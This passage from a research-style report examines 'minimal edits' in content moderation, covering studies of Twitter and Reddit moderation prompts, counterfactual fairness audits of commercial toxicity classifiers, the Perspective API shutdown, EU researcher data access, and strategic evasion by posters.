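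Users in the experiment wrote 438,943 replies that qualified for a prompt, slightly more than half of them in the control group, which never saw one. In the other group, users sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. The researchers then compared 100 revised replies with the originals:

| What the user changed | Share of revised replies | Result |
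|---|---|---|
| Removed profanity or an attack | 37% | Less offensive |
| Nothing of substance | 23% | Equally offensive |
| Disguised a profane word, for example with asterisks | 18% | Equally offensive |
| Abbreviated a profane word or phrase | 9% | Equally offensive |
| Swapped one attack for another | 9% | Equally offensive |
| Added an attack | 3% | More offensive |

Out of every 100 prompts, about eight led to a milder reply and nine to no reply. Disguised and abbreviated words made up over a quarter of the revisions. Some of these users may have wanted to soften their language and others to get past the filter, but the text alone isn't enough to tell which. A minimal edit might have helped the users who changed nothing of substance by showing them which words to change, but it might equally have shown the others which words to disguise.

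Overall, users who received prompts sent 6.4 percent fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.80 per person compared with 6.20). The total number of replies didn't fall. But Twitter counted offensive replies with the same algorithm that triggered the prompt. If a user learned to write a swear word with asterisks and the algorithm missed it, the reply counted as an improvement. Two other results suggest that at least part of the effect is real. Human annotators judged 34 percent of a larger sample of revised replies not to be toxic. Also, 2.9 percent of other people's responses to prompted users were offensive, compared with 3.1 percent in the control group, and people outside the experiment had no prompt to evade.

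The immediate effect faded with repetition. Users cancelled 11 percent of replies the first time they saw the prompt, but with each further prompt they became more likely to send the reply unchanged. Habitual offenders reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else. Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter during the research, recommend changing the prompts' wording and design over time. An edit is different for every post, so it might hold users' interest longer, but this is a guess.

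### Guidance while people write

Reddit's Post Guidance comes closer to a minimal edit because it tells people what to fix. Volunteer moderators of a Reddit community write rules that check drafts for certain patterns. For example, if a rule requires every title to end with a question mark, a user whose title lacks one sees a message and can't submit the post until they add it. The user knows which change will satisfy the rule, although other rules may still block the post.

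In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) tested the feature on 97,616 users in 33 subreddits over 63 days. They randomly gave half the users access to it and followed each user for 28 days.

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
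| Share of submitted posts that stayed up | 43% | 53% |

Users with guidance submitted 13 percent fewer posts, but 5.8 percent more of their posts stayed up (95 percent interval: 0.6 to 11.2 percent). Reddit's automatic filter, AutoModerator, removed 34.9 percent fewer of their posts and comments. Their posts received 28.6 percent more comments from other users. Newcomers and regulars benefited about equally.

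Human moderators, however, removed no fewer posts than before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that, among users who had submitted a post, those with guidance had 17.7 percent more removals by moderators. They suspect that some users exploited the messages. Someone who learns that a word is forbidden might break it up with punctuation so that the automatic filter misses it and a moderator has to remove the post.

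The 17.7 percent increase is consistent with evasion but doesn't measure it, because a fall in the number of submitters could explain most of the increase. Removals by moderators rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percent across all users, including those who never submitted anything. If the number of people submitting posts fell by 13 percent, as the number of posts did, removals per submitter would rise by about 18 percent (1.027 / 0.87) without anyone learning to evade the rules. This would happen if guidance mainly deterred people whose posts AutoModerator would have removed anyway. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the per-submitter comparison may be biased because it leaves out everyone who didn't submit a post.

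The rules in this experiment were mostly simple patterns, such as whether a post contains a question mark. A rule like "Be kind" can't be reduced to such a pattern. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect that language models could extend guidance to rules like this, but warn that moderators would lose some detailed control. Such a system could use a minimal edit as its message, provided someone has checked that the edited text complies with the rule.

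### Explanations after a removal

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18 percent accepted that it was appropriate. According to *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), which summarises the survey, 37 percent didn't understand why their post had been removed and 29 percent were frustrated. A minimal edit could help those who didn't understand by showing what the decision depended on, but it might not persuade anyone that the decision was fair.

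Explanations seem to go with better behaviour later. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have future posts removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports on a study of about 10,000 Reddit users by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu. After a removal, users committed fewer violations and received more upvotes, and the improvement was larger when they received an explanation or guidelines. The benefit may extend to onlookers. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that people who saw explanations addressed to others later posted more than similar users who hadn't seen any.

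These studies are observational, and moderators don't give explanations at random. They may take more trouble over users who seem willing to learn. The removal itself also has an effect, which *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) isolated on ChangeMyView, a subreddit for civil debate. Hours can pass between a rule-breaking comment and its removal, and some users keep commenting in the meantime. The researchers could therefore compare users whose rule-breaking comments had been removed with users whose comments had not been removed yet.

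Srinivasan and colleagues found that removing content reduced rule-breaking in the short term, but found no evidence that it made users less toxic, more persuasive or more active. An experiment on minimal edits would therefore need a control group whose posts are removed but who are not shown an edit. Otherwise, researchers would attribute the effect of the removal to the edit.

Longer explanations aren't always better. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They distinguished users who largely stopped posting ("self-censorship"), users whose later posts were removed unusually often ("resistance") and users who did neither ("compliance"). Each user received a probability for each outcome, with

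P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) · (1 − P(resistance))

Users were most likely to comply after messages from bots. Their average probability of compliance was 0.045 higher than after messages from individual moderators and 0.078 higher than after messages from shared team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally. The result is mildly encouraging for automated edits, although bots and humans may have handled different kinds of posts and users, even within the same category of violation.

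The effect of wording depended on the violation. Long, elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, almost five times as strongly for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. For formatting violations, messages with more logical connectives were associated with less resistance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoned explanations help only when a rule is clear and the user can correct the mistake. A minimal edit fits that description when a post is missing a question mark. It fits less well when a post is hateful, though being short is still an advantage.

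This definition of compliance doesn't distinguish users who learn to follow the rule from those who learn to evade the moderation model, because both keep posting and have few posts removed. Every study that measures improvement by counting later removals has the same problem, and Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research hadn't settled whether explanations lead users to comply or to circumvent moderation. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read a sample of the later posts that stayed up and compare them with the rules.

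Some users may not respond to explanation at all. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities on an experiment with 893 users. They invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. Over the following month, the invited users' toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from a control group's. If an invitation to a whole conversation has no detectable effect, a suggested rewording seems unlikely to reform people who meant to be abusive. It is most likely to help people who misjudged the rule or wrote in anger.

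### Changing the threshold instead of the words

A minimal edit doesn't help someone who wants to keep a reclaimed slur, an insult that the group it targets has taken back for its own use. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tried letting users change the filter instead of the text. "Recourse" here means a person's ability to change a model's decision about them.

They built this into a chatbot whose answers passed through a toxicity classifier with two thresholds, 0.35 and 0.70. The chatbot showed answers that scored below 0.35 as usual and withheld those above 0.70. For an answer in between, it named the most toxic phrases and asked whether the user wanted to see the answer. Users who looked could then allow those phrases for the rest of the conversation.

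Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind talked with the chatbot about identity, once with this option and once with a fixed filter. Chien and colleagues analysed responses from 27 of them. Whenever the chatbot offered a blocked answer, the volunteers chose to see it, and in 68.3 percent of cases they allowed similar phrases from then on. They gave the chatbot an average usability score of 66.8 out of 100 with the option and 58.9 with the fixed filter.

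However, they felt less able to change the chatbot's responses when they had the option, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that the option raised expectations that the chatbot didn't meet. A platform that shows posters an edit could have the same problem if people expect to negotiate the decision but can only accept the suggested wording. The volunteers also looked for ways around the filter without any explanation. One reported trying to work out which questions about identity wouldn't trigger it.

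A chatbot's only reader can decide what to tolerate, but a platform can't let the poster alone set the threshold for a public post that many people will read. It could let readers set their own thresholds, which would keep a reclaimed slur visible to those who accept it, but this wouldn't help a poster whose comment the platform has removed for everyone. The pilot also can't show whether the people most affected would want such a choice. Its volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the social effects of technology, and Chien and colleagues didn't ask whether any belonged to a community that uses reclaimed language.

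## How auditors draw conclusions from many edits

Suppose a moderation model removes "My gay neighbours are moving out" but allows "My straight neighbours are moving out". This edit shows that the word "gay" caused the removal of one post. It doesn't show how often the word has this effect, or whether the model removes other posts for "straight" but not for "gay". To draw conclusions about the whole system, an auditor has to test many edits, and what the results mean depends on how the auditor chose the edits.

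Auditors can fix the edit in advance, for example by swapping "gay" for "straight" in every post, and compare the decisions. This measures how often that word matters, but it misses every word the auditor didn't think of. Alternatively, a program can search each removed post for any change that gets it allowed, which can reveal a word that nobody suspected. But the search keeps only the edits that succeed, so its results can't show how often a word matters.

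### One swap tested on a thousand posts

An auditor takes 1,000 posts, writes each in two versions that name different groups, and runs all 2,000 texts through the moderation model. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Version B removed | Version B allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Version A removed | 100 | 60 |
| Version A allowed | 20 | 820 |

The model removes 16 percent of the A versions and 12 percent of the B versions, a net difference of 4 percentage points.

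In 920 pairs both versions get the same decision, so these pairs don't favour either group. If the group name made no difference on average, the other 80 would split like tosses of a fair coin, about 40 each way, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, turns the actual split into a single number. With b pairs removed only in version A and c removed only in version B, the statistic is

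χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 130,000 audits. The 95 percent interval for the net difference is about 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had found the same removal rates in two unrelated sets of 1,000 posts, the comparable statistic would be only 6.6, because unrelated posts differ in many other ways.

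The result shows that this model removes version A more often on these posts, and that the swapped name is the cause, since nothing else in the text changed. It doesn't show which decisions were wrong. The 60 posts that the model removed only in version A might all be harmless, or they might all break the rule, in which case the model is failing to protect the group in version B. The result also doesn't show that the model removes real posts about group A more often, because real posts may be very different from the ones in the test.

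The net difference can also hide a problem. If the 80 pairs had split 40 to 40, the statistic would be zero, yet changing the group name would still have changed the outcome for 8 percent of the posts. An auditor should therefore report both numbers.

Before publishing the 4-point difference, an auditor should check for repeated templates and for random variation in the model's decisions. The 1,000 pairs may come from only 20 sentence templates, each filled in 50 ways. If one template accounts for most of the 60 pairs that changed in one direction, the finding is about a single sentence, and the test has treated near-copies as independent evidence. The auditor should also submit some posts twice unchanged, because a model whose decisions vary from run to run would inflate the total of 80 changed decisions. That variation wouldn't explain a 60–20 split, though, since random changes should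 fall evenly in both directions.

### Why searched edits need a control

Suppose a program takes 500 removed posts that each mention a group, and finds in each post one word whose deletion gets the post allowed. In 200 cases, that word is the group's name. An auditor might conclude that 40 percent of these removals depended on the group's name.

Counting which words were deleted across many posts is not enough to show which words the moderation system relies on. Several deletions might each have reversed the decision on a post, and the program reported only one of them. If the editor is a language model, it may try group names first because it treats them as sensitive, so the count partly reflects the editor's choices. Some posts also lie so close to the decision boundary that deleting almost any word would reverse the decision.

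To correct for this, the auditor uses random edits of the same size as a control. The auditor deletes the group name from all 500 posts, whether or not the search chose it, and separately deletes one other word at random from each. Say the first deletion saves 210 posts and the second saves 160. Deleting the group name then saves an additional 10 percent of the posts, which is a real effect but much smaller than 40 percent. Both deletions start from the same posts, so McNemar's test applies again. The random word should be similar to the group name, such as another noun, because deleting a word like "the" rarely changes the decision.

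Auditors also need to count the posts for which the search found no edit. If the search covered 800 removed posts and found edits for 500, the other 300 may be the most hateful, and a finding about the 500 won't apply to them.

A good audit can use both designs. The auditor searches half of the posts for suspicious words, then finalizes the list and tests those words on the other half. If the auditor tested them on the same half, a chance pattern that made a word look suspicious would also seem to confirm the suspicion.

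### Where fixed edits come from

In 2019, Sahaj Garg and colleagues gave the group-name swap a formal definition, *counterfactual token fairness*. A classifier with score f satisfies it, within a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every version x′ that names a different group.

The definition makes sense only if both versions deserve the same score, and sometimes they don't. "Black Lives Matter" and "White Lives Matter" differ by one word, but people use them as opposing slogans. Auditors therefore tend to use short, plain sentences where the group name has no special connotation. This makes the comparison fair but excludes much of what people post.

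HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, broadened the approach from group names to other features of language. It is a suite of tests for particular abilities, such as handling negation, recognising a reclaimed slur, or telling hate from *counter-speech*, in which someone quotes or answers hateful language to oppose it. Engineers can use a low score on one test to see what to fix, which they can't do with an overall accuracy figure. Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, failed fewer tests than freely available models but still had trouble with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs.

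### An audit of five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on commercial systems. In 2024 they sent over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective API. Like any paying customer, they could see only what each service returned.

The auditors first measured errors on four public datasets with known labels. The table shows the results for two of them. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with explicit abuse, while ToxiGen contains partly machine-written sentences whose hate is mostly implicit. Each cell shows the share of harmless texts that the service flagged, then the share of hateful texts that it missed.

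| Service | Civil Comments | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% / 20.9% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The 33.2 percent given for OpenAI is probably a misprint. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI was 70.3 percent accurate on ToxiGen. Since half the texts are hateful, that accuracy implies that it missed about 54 percent of the hateful ones. The other figures in the table match their accuracies.

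Most of the services did much worse at catching implicit hate. Perspective missed three quarters of it, which seems partly due to a threshold that was too high. It ranked the texts quite well, giving the hateful text the higher score in 82.9 percent of comparisons between a hateful and a harmless ToxiGen text. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts.

The errors also differed by group. ToxiGen includes 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

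Differences like this could come from the texts rather than the service, for example if the sentences about one group are harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a swap experiment with 34 pairs of words, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. They used 25,738 pairs of sentences from artificial templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain, a dataset of real hateful and harmless posts. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the marginalised version from that of the dominant one, so a negative number means the service scored the marginalised version as more hateful.

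Results for most marginalised groups were negative, though often only slightly. Bias was most consistent against LGBTQIA+ terms, appearing across all services and both sets of sentences. The average was −0.05 for the group as a whole but −0.24 for "gay". Terms for Latin American people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. The swaps changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because a sentence full of abuse already scores close to the maximum.

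An auditor can't tell from the average shift in score how many decisions would change. If a sentence with "gay" scores 0.60 and the "straight" version scores 0.36, the swap reverses the decision at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3 or 0.7. The auditor would need to apply the threshold to both scores in each pair and count the pairs whose decisions differ, as in the thousand-post example.

The swaps and the error rates sometimes gave conflicting results. Google's service made so many errors on texts about Muslims that Hartmann and colleagues expected the swaps to show a large bias, but they found none. They suggest that the service reacts to related words, such as "Islam", that the swap didn't change. This is the weakness of fixed edits, since a finding of no bias applies only to the words on the list.

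To look for other influential words, the team used SHAP to score individual words in texts that the services had misclassified. Terms such as "gay" and "jews" often pushed harmless texts towards a hateful label, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. Two of the researchers also read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. They judged that a neutral mention of a group caused 27 percent of Microsoft's false alarms, 20 percent of Amazon's and 6 percent of Perspective's. They also thought that 13 percent of Perspective's supposed false alarms were in fact hateful and that the dataset had mislabelled them.

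The word lists need the same caution as searched edits. To save queries, Hartmann and colleagues analysed only the errors, and the datasets consist largely of sentences about social groups, so group names had many chances to appear in the lists. The swap experiment is better evidence that these names affect the score, because the researchers chose the words beforehand and counted every outcome. A repeat two months later gave consistent results. These findings all describe the services in 2024, and at least some have probably changed since.

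### Equally good models that disagree

Even without an update, a finding may depend partly on chance. When engineers train a classifier, an arbitrary number called the random seed sets some of the starting values and the order of the training examples. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model.

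At least two of the 35 classifiers disagreed on 34.2 percent of the test texts. In a second family of 16 classifiers, the figure was 23.9 percent. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a court where the verdict depends on which of several equally competent judges gets the case.

The 34 percent figure depends on the number of models, since each additional model is another chance for disagreement. A more useful figure for an auditor is the average disagreement between two models, which was 8.3 percent in the larger family and 6.9 percent in the smaller. On a typical disputed text, about five of the 35 models (14 percent) disagreed with the majority.

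If the rate were 8.3 percent, replacing a company's classifier with an equally accurate one would change 83 of every 1,000 decisions, about as many as the 80 pairs that determined the result of the thousand-post test. A bias from the training data would probably remain after the replacement, but one from the random seed might not. An auditor can distinguish the two only by testing several versions of the classifier.

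Disagreement between models also varied with the target of the text. In the smaller family, racist texts received conflicting decisions more than twice as often as texts demeaning women or men. In both families, models disagreed about texts that all human annotators had agreed on.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because the researchers deliberately used datasets that are hard for classifiers. On three of the four, the published model was right only 58 to 68 percent of the time. The result still matters for minimal edits, which by definition end close to the decision boundary, where equally good models are most likely to disagree.

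### Silent updates and the end of Perspective API

An auditor who returns to the same service a year later may be testing a different model without knowing it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in research that relied on Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users keep an older version. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and warned that it couldn't announce all of them there.

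In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, although the text was the same. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark.

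An auditor who tested version A of the posts before such an update and version B after it would mistake the update's effect for a large bias against group A. Running both versions in random order on the same day avoids this error. Auditors can also detect updates by resubmitting a fixed set of posts at intervals and checking whether their scores change.

Undocumented limits can also mislead auditors. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. Deleting a word past that point would not have changed the score, and an auditor might have concluded that the word didn't matter.

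In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw states that it will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* counts 241 papers that use or study the service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check the Perspective scores in these papers, and benchmarks that depend on those scores will no longer be reproducible.

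The paper's team has preserved and released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Future researchers can compare other models with these scores, but they can't use them to test a new edit, because that requires running the model on a text it hasn't scored. Counterfactual audits of Perspective will be impossible from January 2027 unless Jigsaw releases the model, as the team has asked.

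The paper recommends that new projects use open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, with clear version numbers. OpenAI's free moderation service wouldn't qualify, since users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model. If an open-weight moderation model takes a written policy, an auditor has to save the policy's exact wording along with the model, because the policy affects the model's decisions. The paper acknowledges that Perspective looks bad partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, while its closed competitors have not received similar scrutiny.

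### When a company prepares for the audit

Auditors can compare the size of edits as well as their content. If removed posts about one group need an average of four changed words to be allowed and removed posts about another need two, the model may be harsher on posts about the first group. Those posts may also be more severe, so auditors need to compare posts of similar severity. A company that knows about this test could train its model to pass it.

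*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed how to manipulate counterfactual explanations, using models that predict credit risk and violent crime. The method targets search programs that start at the original input and take small steps, each closer to a good edit. Such a program stops where no small step helps, even if a much smaller edit exists in another direction.

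The dishonest owner trains the model to remain accurate while also controlling what the search finds. The search must find equally large changes for both groups when it starts from people's true records, so that the model looks fair. But it must find much smaller changes for the favoured group when the owner first adds a small, secret adjustment to their records. In one example, the adjustment adds half a year to a man's age. The owner can then offer men an easy way to get a loan, while an auditor who uses the true records sees nothing wrong.

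In data about US communities, the average change needed for a better crime prediction, on the researchers' distance scale, was 35.68 for mostly Black communities and 35.31 for the others. With the secret adjustment, the average for the others fell to 1.76, about a twentieth of what it had been. The manipulated model was right 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for an honest one, so its accuracy would not have raised suspicion. With three other search methods on the same data, the adjustment reduced the changes by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5.

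Slack and colleagues then tested some defences. Adding random noise to each record before the search reduced the hidden advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3 percent, which an auditor might notice. Starting the search from a completely random point was less effective, leaving an advantage of 4.3 times. Limiting the search to fewer features also helped, as did requiring a smaller model, although the smaller model was much less accurate.

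The experiments used rows of numbers, and nobody seems to have tried the same attack on a moderation model. Some ways of searching for text edits would resist it. For example, a program that tries every single-word deletion in a comment can't get stuck, because it checks every option instead of moving step by step from one edit to the next. The nearest equivalent for posts might be a model that becomes lenient when the company makes a trivial change, such as adding an extra space, to posts from accounts it favours. An auditor could check for this by scattering spaces, punctuation marks and emoji through posts about both groups before the search, and seeing whether the gap between the groups' edit sizes widens.

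A company could also cheat more simply by giving the auditor a different model from the one that moderates posts. To detect this, the auditor can randomly sample recent decisions from the platform's records, resubmit those posts with their original context, and compare the new decisions with the recorded ones. If they differ more often than repeated runs of the same model do, the auditor is testing the wrong model or an altered one.

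Secrecy helps auditors counter all of these tricks. The attack in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* assumes the owner knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues expect that fairness auditors may have to publish their methods, as environmental regulators do. An auditor could still publish the method in advance and keep the posts, the swapped words and the random noise private until the audit is over.

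### What access an auditor needs

An auditor needs to run the model many times. At one query per second, the limit Perspective set, the thousand-post test takes 33 minutes, and ten runs of every version take about five and a half hours. Estimating the contribution of each word takes much longer. In *Lost in Moderation*, this took two weeks of continuous requests for Perspective and for Microsoft's service.

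The company also has to identify which model version produced each answer and keep that version available long enough for someone else to repeat the test. Three of the five services in *Lost in Moderation* disclosed no date for their model.

Websites that buy a moderation service usually choose their own score thresholds for removing posts. An audit of the service alone can therefore show that a group name raises the score, but not how many posts a given website removes because of it.

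Finally, the auditor needs real removed posts and whatever else the model received, such as the thread and the account's history. In HateXplain, 85 percent of the sentences that contained the neutral group terms used in the swaps were labeled hateful. A platform's everyday traffic is surely very different, and the auditor can learn which edits matter to its users only from real removals.

### Researcher access under EU law

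Removed posts are no longer public, so outside researchers can usually get them only from the platform. Platforms publish some information about their decisions, but the main legal route to the posts themselves is Article 40 of the DSA. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

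The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to platform data under Article 40. Under paragraph 12, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is publicly accessible on the platform. Under paragraph 4, "vetted" researchers can apply for non-public data. They must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests, protect the data, and study a systemic risk to the EU. Discrimination and harm to freedom of expression count as systemic risks, so an audit of biased removals should qualify.

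Researchers have been able to apply under paragraph 4 since 29 October 2025. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, but it can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had approved none by mid-September, as Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

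One of the rejected requests resembled what a moderation auditor would ask for. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe it in *If at first you don't succeed*. On the day the application portal opened, their team applied to study political content on TikTok. They asked for public posts, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. The Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven criteria. For example, they hadn't sufficiently justified the data they wanted, and had proved their status with documents in a language the regulator couldn't accept. None of the five reasons was that the law excludes such data. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

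Even a successful application might not be enough for an audit that uses edits, because the official guidance doesn't mention letting researchers run new text through the platform's model. It describes them receiving data or analysing it in a secure environment. It also calls for platforms to supply documentation such as changelogs, which could reveal when a model changed. A researcher could perhaps obtain removed posts with their recorded scores but be unable to test edited versions of them.

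Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor its detailed rules on access define "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the word to predefined, anonymised and aggregated datasets. On the platforms' reading, Article 40 wouldn't even cover individual removed posts.

The Commission's enforcement has so far concentrated on public data. It fined X in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on 16 July the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan. In the meantime, researchers can test edits on commercial services and open-weight models, but they need a platform's cooperation to test the model that removes its users' posts.

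## Use of the edits by posters who want to evade the rules

If an edit lets a post evade moderation, an auditor can report it so that engineers can fix the model, but a poster can also use it. In interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), several participants mentioned platforms' belief that more transparency would help "bad actors" manipulate their systems. Whether minimal edits would do this depends on how hard it is for posters to reword a post and how much they could find out on their own.

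### The poster's calculation

Research on *strategic classification* studies people who change what a classifier sees in order to get a better decision. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the standard model in 2016. Suppose a platform removes a post x, and the poster considers a changed version x′. Let v be the value to the poster of having the post stay up, and let c(x, x′) be the cost of the change, including any meaning the poster gives up. In the standard model the poster knows the classifier exactly and makes the change if

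v > c(x, x′)

Real posters don't know the classifier. They have to search for x′, at a cost s, and they can't be sure it will pass. If p is the chance that it passes, the condition becomes

p·v > c(x, x′) + s

A tested edit from the platform lowers s to almost nothing and raises p to nearly 1. If v = 10, c = 3, s = 4 and p = 0.5 without the edit, the poster gives up, because pv = 5 is less than c + s = 7. With the edit, the poster goes ahead, because pv is about 10 and c + s is about 3.

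This works the same way for honest and dishonest posters, but c differs between them. Someone who wrote in anger may lose little by dropping an insult, while someone who meant to insult would lose the point of the post but can disguise the insult and lose almost nothing. The platform's choice of which edit to show therefore matters a great deal.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, adapt the model to social media. Their poster has an honest view x but gains attention by moving towards a harmful trend e. A published post z is worth

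z·e − c‖z − x‖²

if the filter allows it, where c now sets how much the poster dislikes straying from x. Without a filter, the best post is z′ = x + e/(2c). With x = 0, e = 1 and c = 0.5, for example, the poster would go all the way to 1. If the filter blocks everything above 0.6, the poster's best choice is exactly 0.6. In general, a poster whose honest view is allowed retreats to the closest allowed point to z′, which is the minimal edit of the post they wanted to publish.

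Ahmadi and colleagues count this retreat as a benefit and recommend a threshold that leaves a lot of content close to the boundary. They tested the idea only on simulated data. Their model has no separate label for whether a post breaks a rule, so it can't represent an edit that evades the rules.

### Choosing explanations that improve behaviour

Three theoretical results lead to different recommendations about how much to reveal. Researchers tested all three on financial records with simulated applicants, so none shows how real posters would react.

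In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) see people's reactions as an opportunity. In their model, a bank picks at most k profiles that it would approve and shows one of them to each rejected applicant. The applicant changes to match the profile if the benefit outweighs the effort. The bank gains P(repay | x) − γ from approving someone with profile x, where γ is a fixed number that reflects its costs. It therefore shows each applicant the profile with the highest chance of repayment among those the applicant would be willing to reach, even if another is closer.

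The limit k protects the bank's secrets, because someone with enough explanations could reconstruct the whole policy. Finding the best k profiles is NP-hard, but a simple method that adds one profile at a time gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez used loans that LendingClub accepted between 2007 and 2018, and a bank's credit card records. When the bank could show 5 percent of all possible profiles, their explanations earned it more than either giving no explanations or giving those that required the smallest changes from applicants. Choosing the approval policy and the explanations together earned still more, and kept its advantage when applicants often saw a second explanation meant for someone else.

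All this assumes that a profile predicts repayment equally well after someone has changed to match it. That assumption may be reasonable for a customer who pays off debt. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that it can fail, and that distinguishing improvement from gaming requires knowing what causes repayment. The assumption fails completely for an edit made to evade the rules, because the post still contains the same violation.

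Platforms have one advantage over banks, which is that a moderator can read an edited post immediately, while a bank may wait years to learn whether an applicant became a better risk. A platform could therefore borrow the method and, of the edits the poster would accept, show the one that most clearly complies. For the example comment, that might be "These arguments ruin every thread" rather than the shorter edit, which only deletes "get lost".

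### Hiding what lies near the boundary

*Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) assumes the opposite, that every change people make in response to an explanation is gaming. In its setting, an organisation publishes examples with its decisions on them. People know what type of model the organisation uses, and work out from the examples where the decision boundary probably lies. *Margin-distancing* means withholding the examples closest to the boundary, so that people remain too unsure of where it lies to try gaming the decisions.

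Yan and Zhang measure the temptation to change x to x′ by how much the change seems to improve the odds:

π(x, x′) = P(x′ passes) − P(x passes)

They assume that people don't bother if π is below some level κ.

Their simplest case has a single scale from 0 to 10, which could measure how insulting a post is. Suppose a platform's examples show that posts at 4 stay up and posts at 6 come down. Someone who knows only this considers softening a draft from 5.5 to 4.5. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6, the softer draft passes with probability 0.75 and the original with probability 0.25, so π is 0.5. If the platform withholds those examples and the nearest remaining ones are at 2 and 8, π falls to about 0.17.

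Now suppose the platform removes the post at 5.5 and tells the poster that a version at 4.9 would have passed. The poster knows both decisions for certain, so π is 1, the highest possible value. A minimal edit always lies just across the boundary, so it is the kind of example that margin-distancing withholds. Yan and Zhang call counterfactual explanations a "non-starter" if the aim is to prevent gaming.

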